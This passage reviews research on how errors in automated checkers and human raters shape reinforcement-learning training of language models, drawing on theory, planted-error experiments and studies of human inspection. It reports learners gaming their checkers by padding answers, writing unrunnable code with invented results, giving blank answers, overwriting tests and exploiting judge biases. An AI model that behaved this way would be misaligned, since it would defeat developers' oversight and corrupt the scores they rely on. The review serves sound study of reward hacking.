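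That version penalises moving away from the previous model. Without the penalty, a rare behaviour in Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO grows at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency, so one that is a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as long to become common.

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. Suppose the model used a trick with probability ε before training and now uses it every time, but otherwise in the same way. Each output is then 1/ε times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/ε). This is 4.6 for a trick that started at 1% and 9.2 for one that started at one in 10,000.

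*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if the developer subtracts λ times the divergence from the approval score, a model under idealised training can diverge by no more than its gain in approval divided by λ. In the example, average approval can rise from 0.307 to 1, so any λ above 0.15 prevents the trick from becoming universal. But this penalty limits how far the model moves in any direction, including towards better honest work.

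It also makes random errors more harmful. Suppose a learner starts with 30% correct answers and can freely shift probability towards the correct ones. With λ = 0.25, it would end at 96% correct under a perfect inspector, but at 83% under one who randomly rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones.

### When accepted errors grow

The two-style example holds honest accuracy at 30%. Real learners also get better at honest work, so accepted errors have to grow faster than correct answers to make up a larger share of approved answers. To work out when this happens, Moya and colleagues divide answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, with probabilities *g*, *h* and *n*, and assume that the inspector never rejects a correct answer. Training increases the total probability of approval, *g* + *h*. The objective depends only on this total, so the share of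 accepted errors within it, *q* = *h*/(*g* + *h*), depends on how the learner's parameters link the three groups.

For each group, there is a direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Write these gradients as the vectors **s**_G for correct answers, **s**_H for accepted errors and **s**_N for rejected answers. The share *q* grows exactly when

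(**s**_H − **s**_G) · (**s**_G − **s**_N) + *q*‖**s**_H − **s**_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. This could happen if correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones and accepted errors sound more confident still. Rewarding correct answers would then also teach the model to sound confident. The term is negative when the changes that produce correct answers displace accepted errors.

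The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors also receive approval, so they push the parameters toward producing more such errors, in proportion to their share. As that share grows, the push gets stronger, which can increase the share further.

In one simulation, answers to eight prompts shared the same few parameters. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4*q*, so accepted errors would gain share from the start if they made up more than a quarter of accepted answers. When these errors started at 10% of accepted answers, correctness and approval rose together. At 50%, correctness fell from the start while approval rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first, because training also turned rejected answers into correct ones, then fell while approval kept rising. A small language model trained with ordinary sampled updates also lost correctness as its approval rose.

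### Why it matters how many prompts a trick works on

Accepted errors can also lose share. In an example from Moya and colleagues, a single prompt has three possible answers, one from each group, and each answer has its own adjustable parameter. Training raises an accepted answer's parameter in proportion to how often the learner already gives that answer. Accepted errors therefore gain share only if *h* exceeds *g*, meaning they already make up more than half of what the inspector accepts. With the starting frequencies from the two-style example, the correct answer's parameter would rise about 30 times as fast as the trick's, and the trick would lose share. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern among several correct ways of solving a prompt, where the one that starts out most common eventually crowds out the others.

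The trick can still win if it works on many prompts. Suppose there are *m* prompts, each with its own correct answer and its own parameter for that answer, but a single parameter controls the trick on all of them. Approval on one prompt then strengthens only that prompt's correct answer, while approval on every prompt strengthens the trick. Moya and colleagues do not treat this case, but the same calculation gives the condition

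*h* > *g*/*m*.

At the starting frequencies in the example, the trick gains share once there are 30 prompts. Egashira and colleagues used 32,000 different problems in their runs, and with that many, a trick that appears once in 100,000 answers would gain share.

Honest skills also carry over between prompts, which raises the threshold frequency at which a trick must start to become more common. If each honest skill solves 50 out of 1,000 prompts, the threshold is about 1.5%, so a trick that starts at 1% becomes less common. If each skill solves only 20, the threshold is 0.6% and the same trick becomes more common. If a single skill solves all 1,000, the threshold returns to half of the accepted answers. The two-style example is the opposite extreme, in which the learner cannot improve its honest work at all.

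Some blind spots are therefore much more dangerous than others. An inspector who has the wrong date for a battle will reward a wrong answer to one question, while one who trusts any answer with a footnote will reward the same trick on every question. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that systematic errors tied to particular inputs, which the learner cannot trigger at will, gradually erode accuracy or stay bounded.

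*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on test suites that let some faulty programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes this to the suites' positive *J*, meaning they were too lenient but still distinguished correct programs from faulty ones on average. It also found that close to half of the reward for wrong acceptances went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be predicted in advance. Errors tied to particular tasks would be hard to turn into a general trick, which may be another reason they didn't spread.

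### What the training record cannot show

In the two-style example with the blind inspector, a developer sees average approval climb from 0.31 to 1.00. Approval would climb in exactly the same way if the learner had found a method that always works.

Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same inspector. Every approved answer is correct in one world, while some are wrong in the other. Training starts from the same model in both, with the same random draws, so the first answers are identical, and therefore so are the verdicts and the first update. The same holds at every later step, so the two worlds end with identical records of every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter. An alarm that relies only on the record must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither.

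Knowing that some approved answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. In a third world, the second world's accepted errors are correct and its correct answers are accepted errors. The record is still the same, so any guess about whether a particular approved answer is correct will be right in one of these two worlds and wrong in the other. So no automatic adjustment based on the record, including the divergence penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also suppressing correct answers, because any error it suppresses in one world is a correct answer in the other.

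The proof rules out guarantees for methods that use only the record. Someone who understands the task may still do well, for instance by looking up the references the learner cites. Moya and colleagues propose a correction that uses audits of true correctness. But having the same inspector check more answers cannot help, because the extra verdicts contain the same errors.

### The earlier theory of corrupted rewards

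Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already used a similar argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They distinguish noisy rewards, which are right on average, from corrupt ones, which can be consistently wrong in particular situations. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

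If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false or the readings for useful work, such as baking cakes, are false. Every possible world has a mirror world in which good and bad are swapped but the sensor readings are the same, so the robot loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Every learner's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible learner.

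Limiting the corruption to a few situations may not help much. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt situations and many good ones, where the learner still settles permanently in a corrupt one. If 100 situations might be corrupt, it gets 1% of the reward that an informed agent would collect. The same can happen to a learner that seeks the true reward and treats the readings only as evidence of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner gets a reading for a situation only while it is in that situation, so no other evidence contradicts an inflated reading.

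One remedy is to collect evidence about a situation from outside it. A person in the kitchen could tell the robot what showering is worth. If at most two of five sources are corrupt, a majority vote gives the right answer. The vote would still fail if all five inspectors had the same blind spot, and Everitt and colleagues note that the impossibility result applies again if every source may be wrong in a consistent way.

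The learner can also choose at random among many highly rewarded situations instead of always taking the top one, a method called quantilisation. If no more than 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good ones are common, the average loss is at most about 6%. This works only if the learner chooses randomly among different sources of reward. Choosing at random among thousands of strategies gives no protection if they all lead to the same corrupt situation, and the same problem arises if the learner can word a single trick in thousands of ways.

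## Training experiments with errors put in on purpose

Researchers can measure how an inspector's errors affect a learner only if they know which verdicts were wrong, and with human verdicts they often can't be sure. Most experiments therefore use a program as the inspector, on tasks such as arithmetic where the true answer is easy to compute. The researchers add a known error to a copy of a perfect inspector, train a learner on the faulty copy's verdicts, and score the learner with the perfect inspector. If a second learner trained on the perfect inspector's verdicts does better, the error is the likely reason.

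### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the sums. Some of the faulty checkers made random errors, and others made systematic ones, such as accepting every answer that contained a certain word. The table gives the percentage of 500 new sums that each model solved after training.

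| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

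With random errors or systematic false rejections, the models improved more slowly but mostly ended near the clean score, which Egashira and colleagues call delay. When the checker accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled well short of the clean score, which they call a plateau. When it accepted the word "python", accuracy collapsed, and Qwen lost abilities it had before training. It had solved 86% of the sums at least once in sixteen attempts, and that share fell to 4% after training with "python".

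The two words had such different effects because the models also adopted a way of answering that went with each word. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began with it and then usually worked through the sum properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote program code it could not run, then made up a result.

Training plateaus when the checker accepts nearly every answer. With the checker that accepted near misses, the false-acceptance rate approached 100% by about step 50. The algorithm learns from score differences between answers to the same sum, and by then there were hardly any differences left.

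The same outcomes appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model of 32 billion parameters.

### Which blind spots the learners exploited

To predict the outcome from the untrained model's behaviour, Egashira and colleagues defined a phrase's conditional advantage. They first gave each answer *y* the advantage *A*\*(*y*) it would earn from a perfect checker, which is its score minus the average score for the same sum, divided by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage of a phrase *t* is then

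*C*(*t*) = the average of *A*\*(*y*) over all answers *y* that contain *t*.

The study then trained OLMo about sixty times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing one particular three-word phrase. The measure is positive if answers with the phrase are right more often than other answers to the same sum. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
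|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of correct working ("add 740.756 to the result"), so the model learned them along with the arithmetic and plateaued. "Reason step by" came from the instructions, and the model eventually repeated the instructions instead of answering. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the one that was common at the start took over.

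The phrase "Let me verify" died out even though it always won approval. This is surprising because, in the two-style example of the previous section, a trick that always wins approval spreads however rare it is at first. The model probably learned to add correctly, and correct answers displaced the phrase before approval could make it common. If so, this is a case of what Moya and colleagues call negative leakage.

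Models did not always produce the answers that a blind spot would let through. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. Checkers that accepted any answer within a certain length range usually did little harm, because the models had trouble producing answers of that length. They did more harm when the range was around 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length that answers reached anyway.

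A partial blind spot did less damage than a complete one. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was very slow but didn't collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word. That fits the calculation in the previous section, since models that worked out these sums could eventually get about 90% of them right.

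### A narrower error that did more harm

The checker that accepted near misses did so both above and below the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of wrong answers it accepted by accepting near misses on only one side. This version made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and a learner's answers scatter by up to 5 on either side of the number it aims for. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, answers aimed at 100 are always accepted, so the learner has no reason to aim elsewhere. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 fails about half the time and aiming for 105 never fails, so the learner learns to overestimate. A manager who questions every low cost estimate but no high one would teach estimators to do the same. That manager would still make fewer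 mistakes than one who questions no estimates at all.

### False rejections that a learner can avoid

Systematic false rejections, even extreme ones, did much less harm. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that confused the program identifying the language. After these changes, both models learned to do addition.

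A learner that gets around a false rejection still has to be correct to win approval, whereas one that exploits a false acceptance doesn't. Getting around a rejection can still cause problems, for example if the learner switches to another language when users wanted English. Sometimes the learner can't get around it, as when a checker rejects every answer on some subject, and then it would learn nothing about that subject.

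Calling the loss a "delay" can also understate it when training stops at a fixed point. OLMo ended at 84.6%, nine points below the clean run, when the checker rejected correct answers that lacked a common formatting mark. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of such an error, in which a checker that expects 1/3 may reject 12/36. Gupta and Joshi report that in that paper's experiment with format-dependent rejections, the learner scored 20.4 without correction for the errors and 31.2 with it.

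### Passing a check by padding

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested shortcuts that developers do take when they build checkers. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. The model had to name which of the request's ten features had decided the outcome, and the researchers could compute the exact answer in every case. A perfect explanation scores 1.

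The model's true score started at 0.731, and training with an exact checker raised it to 0.871 on average. Another checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Naming extra features never lowers the score on that test, and the model learned to add unnecessary ones. In one late example, it named eight features when three had decided the case. In the first of two runs with this checker, the model's true score fell to 0.667 while the checker scored it at 0.940. In the second run, the true score ended at 0.639.

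A checker that used an outdated rulebook did no measurable harm, with final scores of 0.875 and 0.840. It often gave the wrong score, but it still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the algorithm learns mainly from the ranking.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment with different software and a second model, the true score ended below that of the exact-checker run in all ten repetitions. The loss was much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference after several planned follow-up tests. Exploitation seems to be a robust result, but how much it lowers the true score is hard to predict.

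### Do random errors do lasting harm?

Rad and colleagues predict that random errors mostly slow learning as long as *J* is above zero. The experiments seem to disagree about this.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the checker's verdicts on a random share of the questions, so that on those questions it approved every wrong answer and rejected every right one. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the test set MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all verdicts were correct. With 50% reversed, where *J* is zero, the model failed to learn.

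Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put the errors in the answer key instead. They started with a set of wrong answers that another team had collected from a Qwen model and used for training with little apparent drop in performance. About 16% of these "wrong" answers were actually right. Zhu and Kang removed them and trained the same model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with a correct key. The average drop in score over several tests grew steadily, from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was.

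Gupta and Joshi argue that the two results are compatible because the errors were of different types. A reversed question rewards all mistakes equally and so doesn't push the model toward any one of them, but a wrong answer key rewards a particular mistake, in this case one the model already tended to make. The model received 149% more approval with the wrong key than with the right one. Errors from wrong keys are systematic and easy for the model to reach, but each applies to a single question, which may be why the model lost only 9 points.

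This explanation accounts for much of the disagreement, but several results don't fit it:

- Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions. *J* was still 0.4, so it should only have learned more slowly.
- Zhu and Kang also tried a key of random numbers, which hardly any answer could match. *J* is then about zero and the model should have learned nothing, but it ended 7 to 28 points below where it had started.
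- El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reversed individual verdicts at random and, by Gupta and Joshi's account, measured losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of this may come from their setup, which left out the usual limit on how far a single update can move the model.
- Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, gave small Qwen models more attempts per question to make up for random errors. The gap in accuracy persisted, and each increase in computing helped less than the one before.

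There are also reasons to discount the most reassuring result, in which Qwen reached 72% accuracy with a bad checker. In a further experiment, Lv and colleagues never checked the answers and rewarded only stock phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the model began to ramble past its length limit, so the 72% is weak evidence of how well learners tolerate errors. Gupta and Joshi add that a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so many of the problems were probably in its training data.

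The experiments also give conflicting results on which type of random error is worse. Rad and colleagues found false acceptances more damaging at the same *J*, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that false rejections lowered accuracy faster. Egashira and colleagues found that false acceptances harmed Qwen more and false rejections harmed OLMo more, so the answer may depend on the model.

Random errors can therefore do lasting and sometimes large harm in a training run of realistic length. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, they did about as much harm as the padding. One checker had a 30% chance of misreading whether an explanation named each of ten features, and the model's true score ended at 0.641, below its starting point. This was a severe test, since the checker misread at least one feature in about 97% of explanations. With a 5% chance of error per feature, the model's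 true score still improved to 0.821.

But a developer who sees only the checker's scores would notice just one of the two kinds of harm. The checker with 30% misreadings gave its model a final score of 0.456, lower than the true one, so the developer would know something was wrong, whereas the checker that rewarded padding gave near-perfect scores while the explanations got worse.

### Flaws that nobody planted

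Learners have also exploited flaws that the researchers did not put there. In many of these cases the checker was a language model, and Gupta and Joshi collect several of them. In one, certain stock openings could get an output approved whatever followed, and 94% of the learner's outputs came to consist of one such opening. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the checker approved blank answers, which the learner settled on within about 170 steps.

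Agrawal (2026), in *VeriGate*, used a model that scores each step of a solution. When the learner trained directly on those scores, the scores rose but the number of correct final answers stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi report that a smaller learner fell from 71% to 31% on a set of school mathematics problems.

Simple checking programs have blind spots too. One checker for logic puzzles tested whether the model had labelled each example correctly, but not whether it had found the rule behind the labels. From about training step 250, the model increasingly listed the labels one by one instead of stating the rule. Most checkers for mathematics look only at the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. According to *FAPO* (2026), rewarding guesses and skipped steps produces quick gains early in training, but the model then keeps these habits.

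Models in training do not exploit every flaw. The leaky test suites in the previous section raised the training score by about 8 points without lowering accuracy on new problems. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a program let each of eight models overwrite the test it was about to take, but only two learned to do so. Another team planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models in training found six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

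Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models that judge answers more often err by accepting wrong ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a substantial share of the answers accepted by three types of checker were wrong, and warns that rewarding them reinforces shortcuts. Since exploitable false acceptances caused nearly all the collapses, switching from answer keys to AI judges can be risky even if the judges make fewer mistakes overall.

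### Simulated raters

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) simulated human feedback in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. A language model played fourteen characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive, and rated answers from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a second system to predict these ratings, with and without deliberate errors in the training data. With large random errors in 30% of the ratings, the system explained more than half of the variation in ratings, compared with about 58% without added errors. It explained less than 40% when half of the ratings came from characters who were consistently too generous or too harsh, or who avoided extreme scores.

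These errors are not blind spots, although the result looks like evidence that systematic errors are worse. A rater who gives every answer two points too many still ranks the answers correctly. If only some raters are generous, an answer's score depends on who rated it, which adds random error for the learner. The experiment also had no learner optimizing for approval, so nothing could have exploited a blind spot.

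### From programs to people

Approval affects training in the same way whether it comes from a program or a person. These experiments give good reason to expect that a kind of fault will spread if people reliably approve it and the learner produces it often enough.

But people are less consistent than the faulty checkers. Few human blind spots are complete, and the "python" trick was no longer worth using on easy sums when it worked only half the time. People can also change their minds, and they would soon notice if the answers went blank or all opened with the same phrase. Padding and lucky guesses would be harder to notice, because padded answers look thorough and lucky guesses are correct.

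Neither difference helps much if the learner is trained on scores from a reward model instead of directly on a person's ratings. The reward model scores the same answer the same way every time, and suspicious patterns don't change its scoring, at least until developers retrain it. Lv and colleagues trained three reward models on human ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The best matched the human choice in 85% of new cases, but a learner trained on it did only slightly better than one trained on a model that matched in 75%. A learner trained on the 65% model did much worse, possibly in part because that model's scores clustered near the middle of the scale, leaving only small differences to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, so we can't tell from it whether any of the learners exploited a blind spot.

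The range of models trained is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. A more capable model might find tricks that these models could not, or might need tricks less because it can do the tasks without them.

Zhu and Kang provide the most direct evidence on human mistakes. They sampled 600 examples from a widely used set of database questions with reference answers written by people, and found errors in 372. They corrected the errors and trained five models, of 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. An algorithm designed to compensate for random errors didn't reliably close the gap, although it had worked elsewhere on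 errors that were random. One possible explanation is that the people who wrote the answers tended to make the same mistakes, for instance by misreading an ambiguous question in the same way, but Zhu and Kang did not test this.

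## Are the errors of human inspectors random or predictable?

Zhu and Kang's database answers show that people make many mistakes, but not whether different people make the same ones. An accuracy rate doesn't show this either, since the tired proofreader and the footnote-skipper from the earlier example are equally accurate. The difference between them shows up only when each rereads the same book, when a colleague with the same habit reads it too, or when somebody counts the misses by location.

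| | Tired proofreader | Footnote-skipper |
|---|---|---|
| Misprints missed | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Missed on both of two readings | 2 | 20 |
| Misprints on which a like-minded colleague agrees | 164 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Missed by both colleagues | 2 | 20 |
| Footnote misprints missed | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Agreement between raters is a common measure of quality, but here the pair that agrees more does worse. The two footnote-skippers agree about every misprint, yet together they let through ten times as many as the two tired proofreaders, who disagree about 36.

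Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, turned the second reading into a measurement. They asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice, shuffled among hundreds of others. Suppose someone misses a fraction *P*₁ of the Ts the first time, *P*₂ the second time and *P*₁₂ both times. If the misses are random, *P*₁₂ should equal *P*₁ · *P*₂. If they are fully repeatable, it should equal the smaller of *P*₁ and *P*₂. In between, the fraction of targets that the person reliably overlooks is

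*d* = (*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂).

For the tired proofreader *d* is zero, and for the footnote-skipper it is 0.1, which is the footnotes' share of the misprints.

When the letters were white on plain grey, people missed Ts in plain view but did not tend to miss the same ones again, and *d* was indistinguishable from zero. When the letters varied in contrast against a mottled background, roughly like a mammogram, people tended to miss the same faint Ts again, while their misses of clear ones stayed mostly random. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) describes a follow-up with eye tracking and a box drawn around every letter. People missed fewer faint Ts with the boxes, mainly because they looked at places they had skipped before. If reading is anything like searching, reviewers will miss obvious faults at random but will repeatedly miss the same subtle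 ones.

A second reading shows that a person keeps missing certain faults, but not what those faults have in common or whether other people miss them too. Whether other people miss them matters because training a reward model on many raters partly cancels out individual blind spots but not shared ones. Counting misses by feature shows what the missed faults have in common, but only for features that somebody thought to record.

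### Trusting a model that is usually right

An inspector who knows that a system is usually right has a reason to accept its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how this affects people's judgement. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered first alone, then again after questioning a language model. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time, and had chosen the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four.

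Alone, people got 55% right. After talking to the model they got 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying it.

When the model was wrong, 72 of the 192 people (38%) still ended up with the right answer. On the other questions, about 82% did, judging from the overall score. As inspectors, then, they accepted roughly 62% of the model's wrong answers and rejected 18% of its right ones, which gives a *J* of only about 0.2. They had some ability to tell the difference, since the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong (changes in log-odds of 1.51 and 0.80). But on average they still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong.

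If people accepted 62% of wrong answers whatever the answers contained, their errors would be random, so evidence of a blind spot has to come from which wrong answers they caught. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome the model's mistake. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the model's replies, or both. Much of their success therefore depended on the model being inconsistent, and a model that learned to give the same wrong account every time would have found a systematic blind spot. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

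Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more sceptical. The conversation multiplied their odds on the model's answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Overall, they scored 73% and the others 69%, and the planned comparison showed no reliable difference in how much the two groups improved.

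The second study gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

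The research made people more confident in the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This happened even among those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have trusted its conclusion more each time they confirmed one.

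The spread of the scores suggests that people went wrong on the same questions. If everyone without the list had had an independent 26% chance of error on every question, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, but the actual figure was four. The researchers' statistical model also supports this, because the log-odds that people gave to the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Ten others who did the research without an AI answer also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106.

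Deferring to a model can be sensible for someone who would otherwise be right 55% of the time. But if twenty people defer to the same model, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the model's output.

### Confident wording and tidy formatting

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

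| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but in authoritative answers they reported only one for every eleven the researchers reported. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count may be biased, but it would have to be very inaccurate to explain a gap this large.

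Carelessness is not a good explanation either. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up, and in an earlier round of the same project, workers passed over 97% of the attention checks. Agreement about factual errors in that round was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers considered this good, but people who overlook the same errors will also agree, as with the footnote-skippers.

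The crowdworkers also let their judgment of one quality affect their judgment of another. When shown an answer to a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, though it was no less accurate.

The evidence that formatting sways people is weaker. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. But better answers may well be longer and better organised, so users might have been rewarding quality. Zhang and colleagues also made pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time. Only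 AI judges compared these pairs, so how much formatting alone sways people remains unknown.

### Verdicts that change

Some human judgements look random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had rated the same thing more than once. One annotator had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, and a few of the requests were rewordings of others. The same person's ratings of a request and its rewording differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

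Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this instability makes ratings more lenient overall, in which case averaging over many raters would not remove its effect. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link between inconsistency and leniency may be partly an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The comparison is also between different people, so it doesn't show that anyone becomes more lenient when unsure.

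The 2024 letter-search test works because the experimenter knows where the T is. Ratings of harm or helpfulness have no known correct answer, so a repeated mistake looks like reliability. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, would pass every consistency check.

Developers who read raters' explanations to find blind spots could be misled, because raters can invent their reasons afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One described an answer they had just rejected as "specific and accurate", even though it contained factual errors. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were random, since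 nobody asked participants to choose again.

Wu also found that a reward model can turn random errors into a pattern. After Wu reversed a random half of the preferences in a dataset, the labels contained no information about which answers were better. A reward model trained on them still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the labels were intact. So even if every human error were random, the reward model that scores the learner's answers might have a systematic preference.

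### Rare faults

People who inspect luggage or medical scans seldom have anything to find, and the same will be true of people who review the outputs of a good AI system. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss a target. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the same effect appears in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

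Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, by a large margin of 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity has no consistent effect on how well people can tell a target from a harmless object. The true effect on how much evidence people demand may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

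In a standard model of detection, an inspector forms an impression of how faulty each output is and rejects those above a threshold. Suppose these impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for sound outputs and around 2.5 for faulty ones. With a threshold of 1.25, the inspector misses 11% of the faults and wrongly rejects 11% of the sound outputs, so *J* is 0.79. If faults become rare and the inspector raises the threshold to 2, the inspector misses 31% of the faults and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound outputs, and *J* falls to 0.67.

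When faults are rare, the threshold is higher whatever a fault's content, but the miss rate rises more for subtle faults than for obvious ones. Inspectors would go from almost never missing an obvious fault, with an average impression of 4, to missing it 2% of the time. For a subtle fault, with an average impression of 1.5, the miss rate would rise from 40% to 69%. If a learner makes fewer mistakes overall, inspectors could therefore become more likely to miss the subtle ones that remain.

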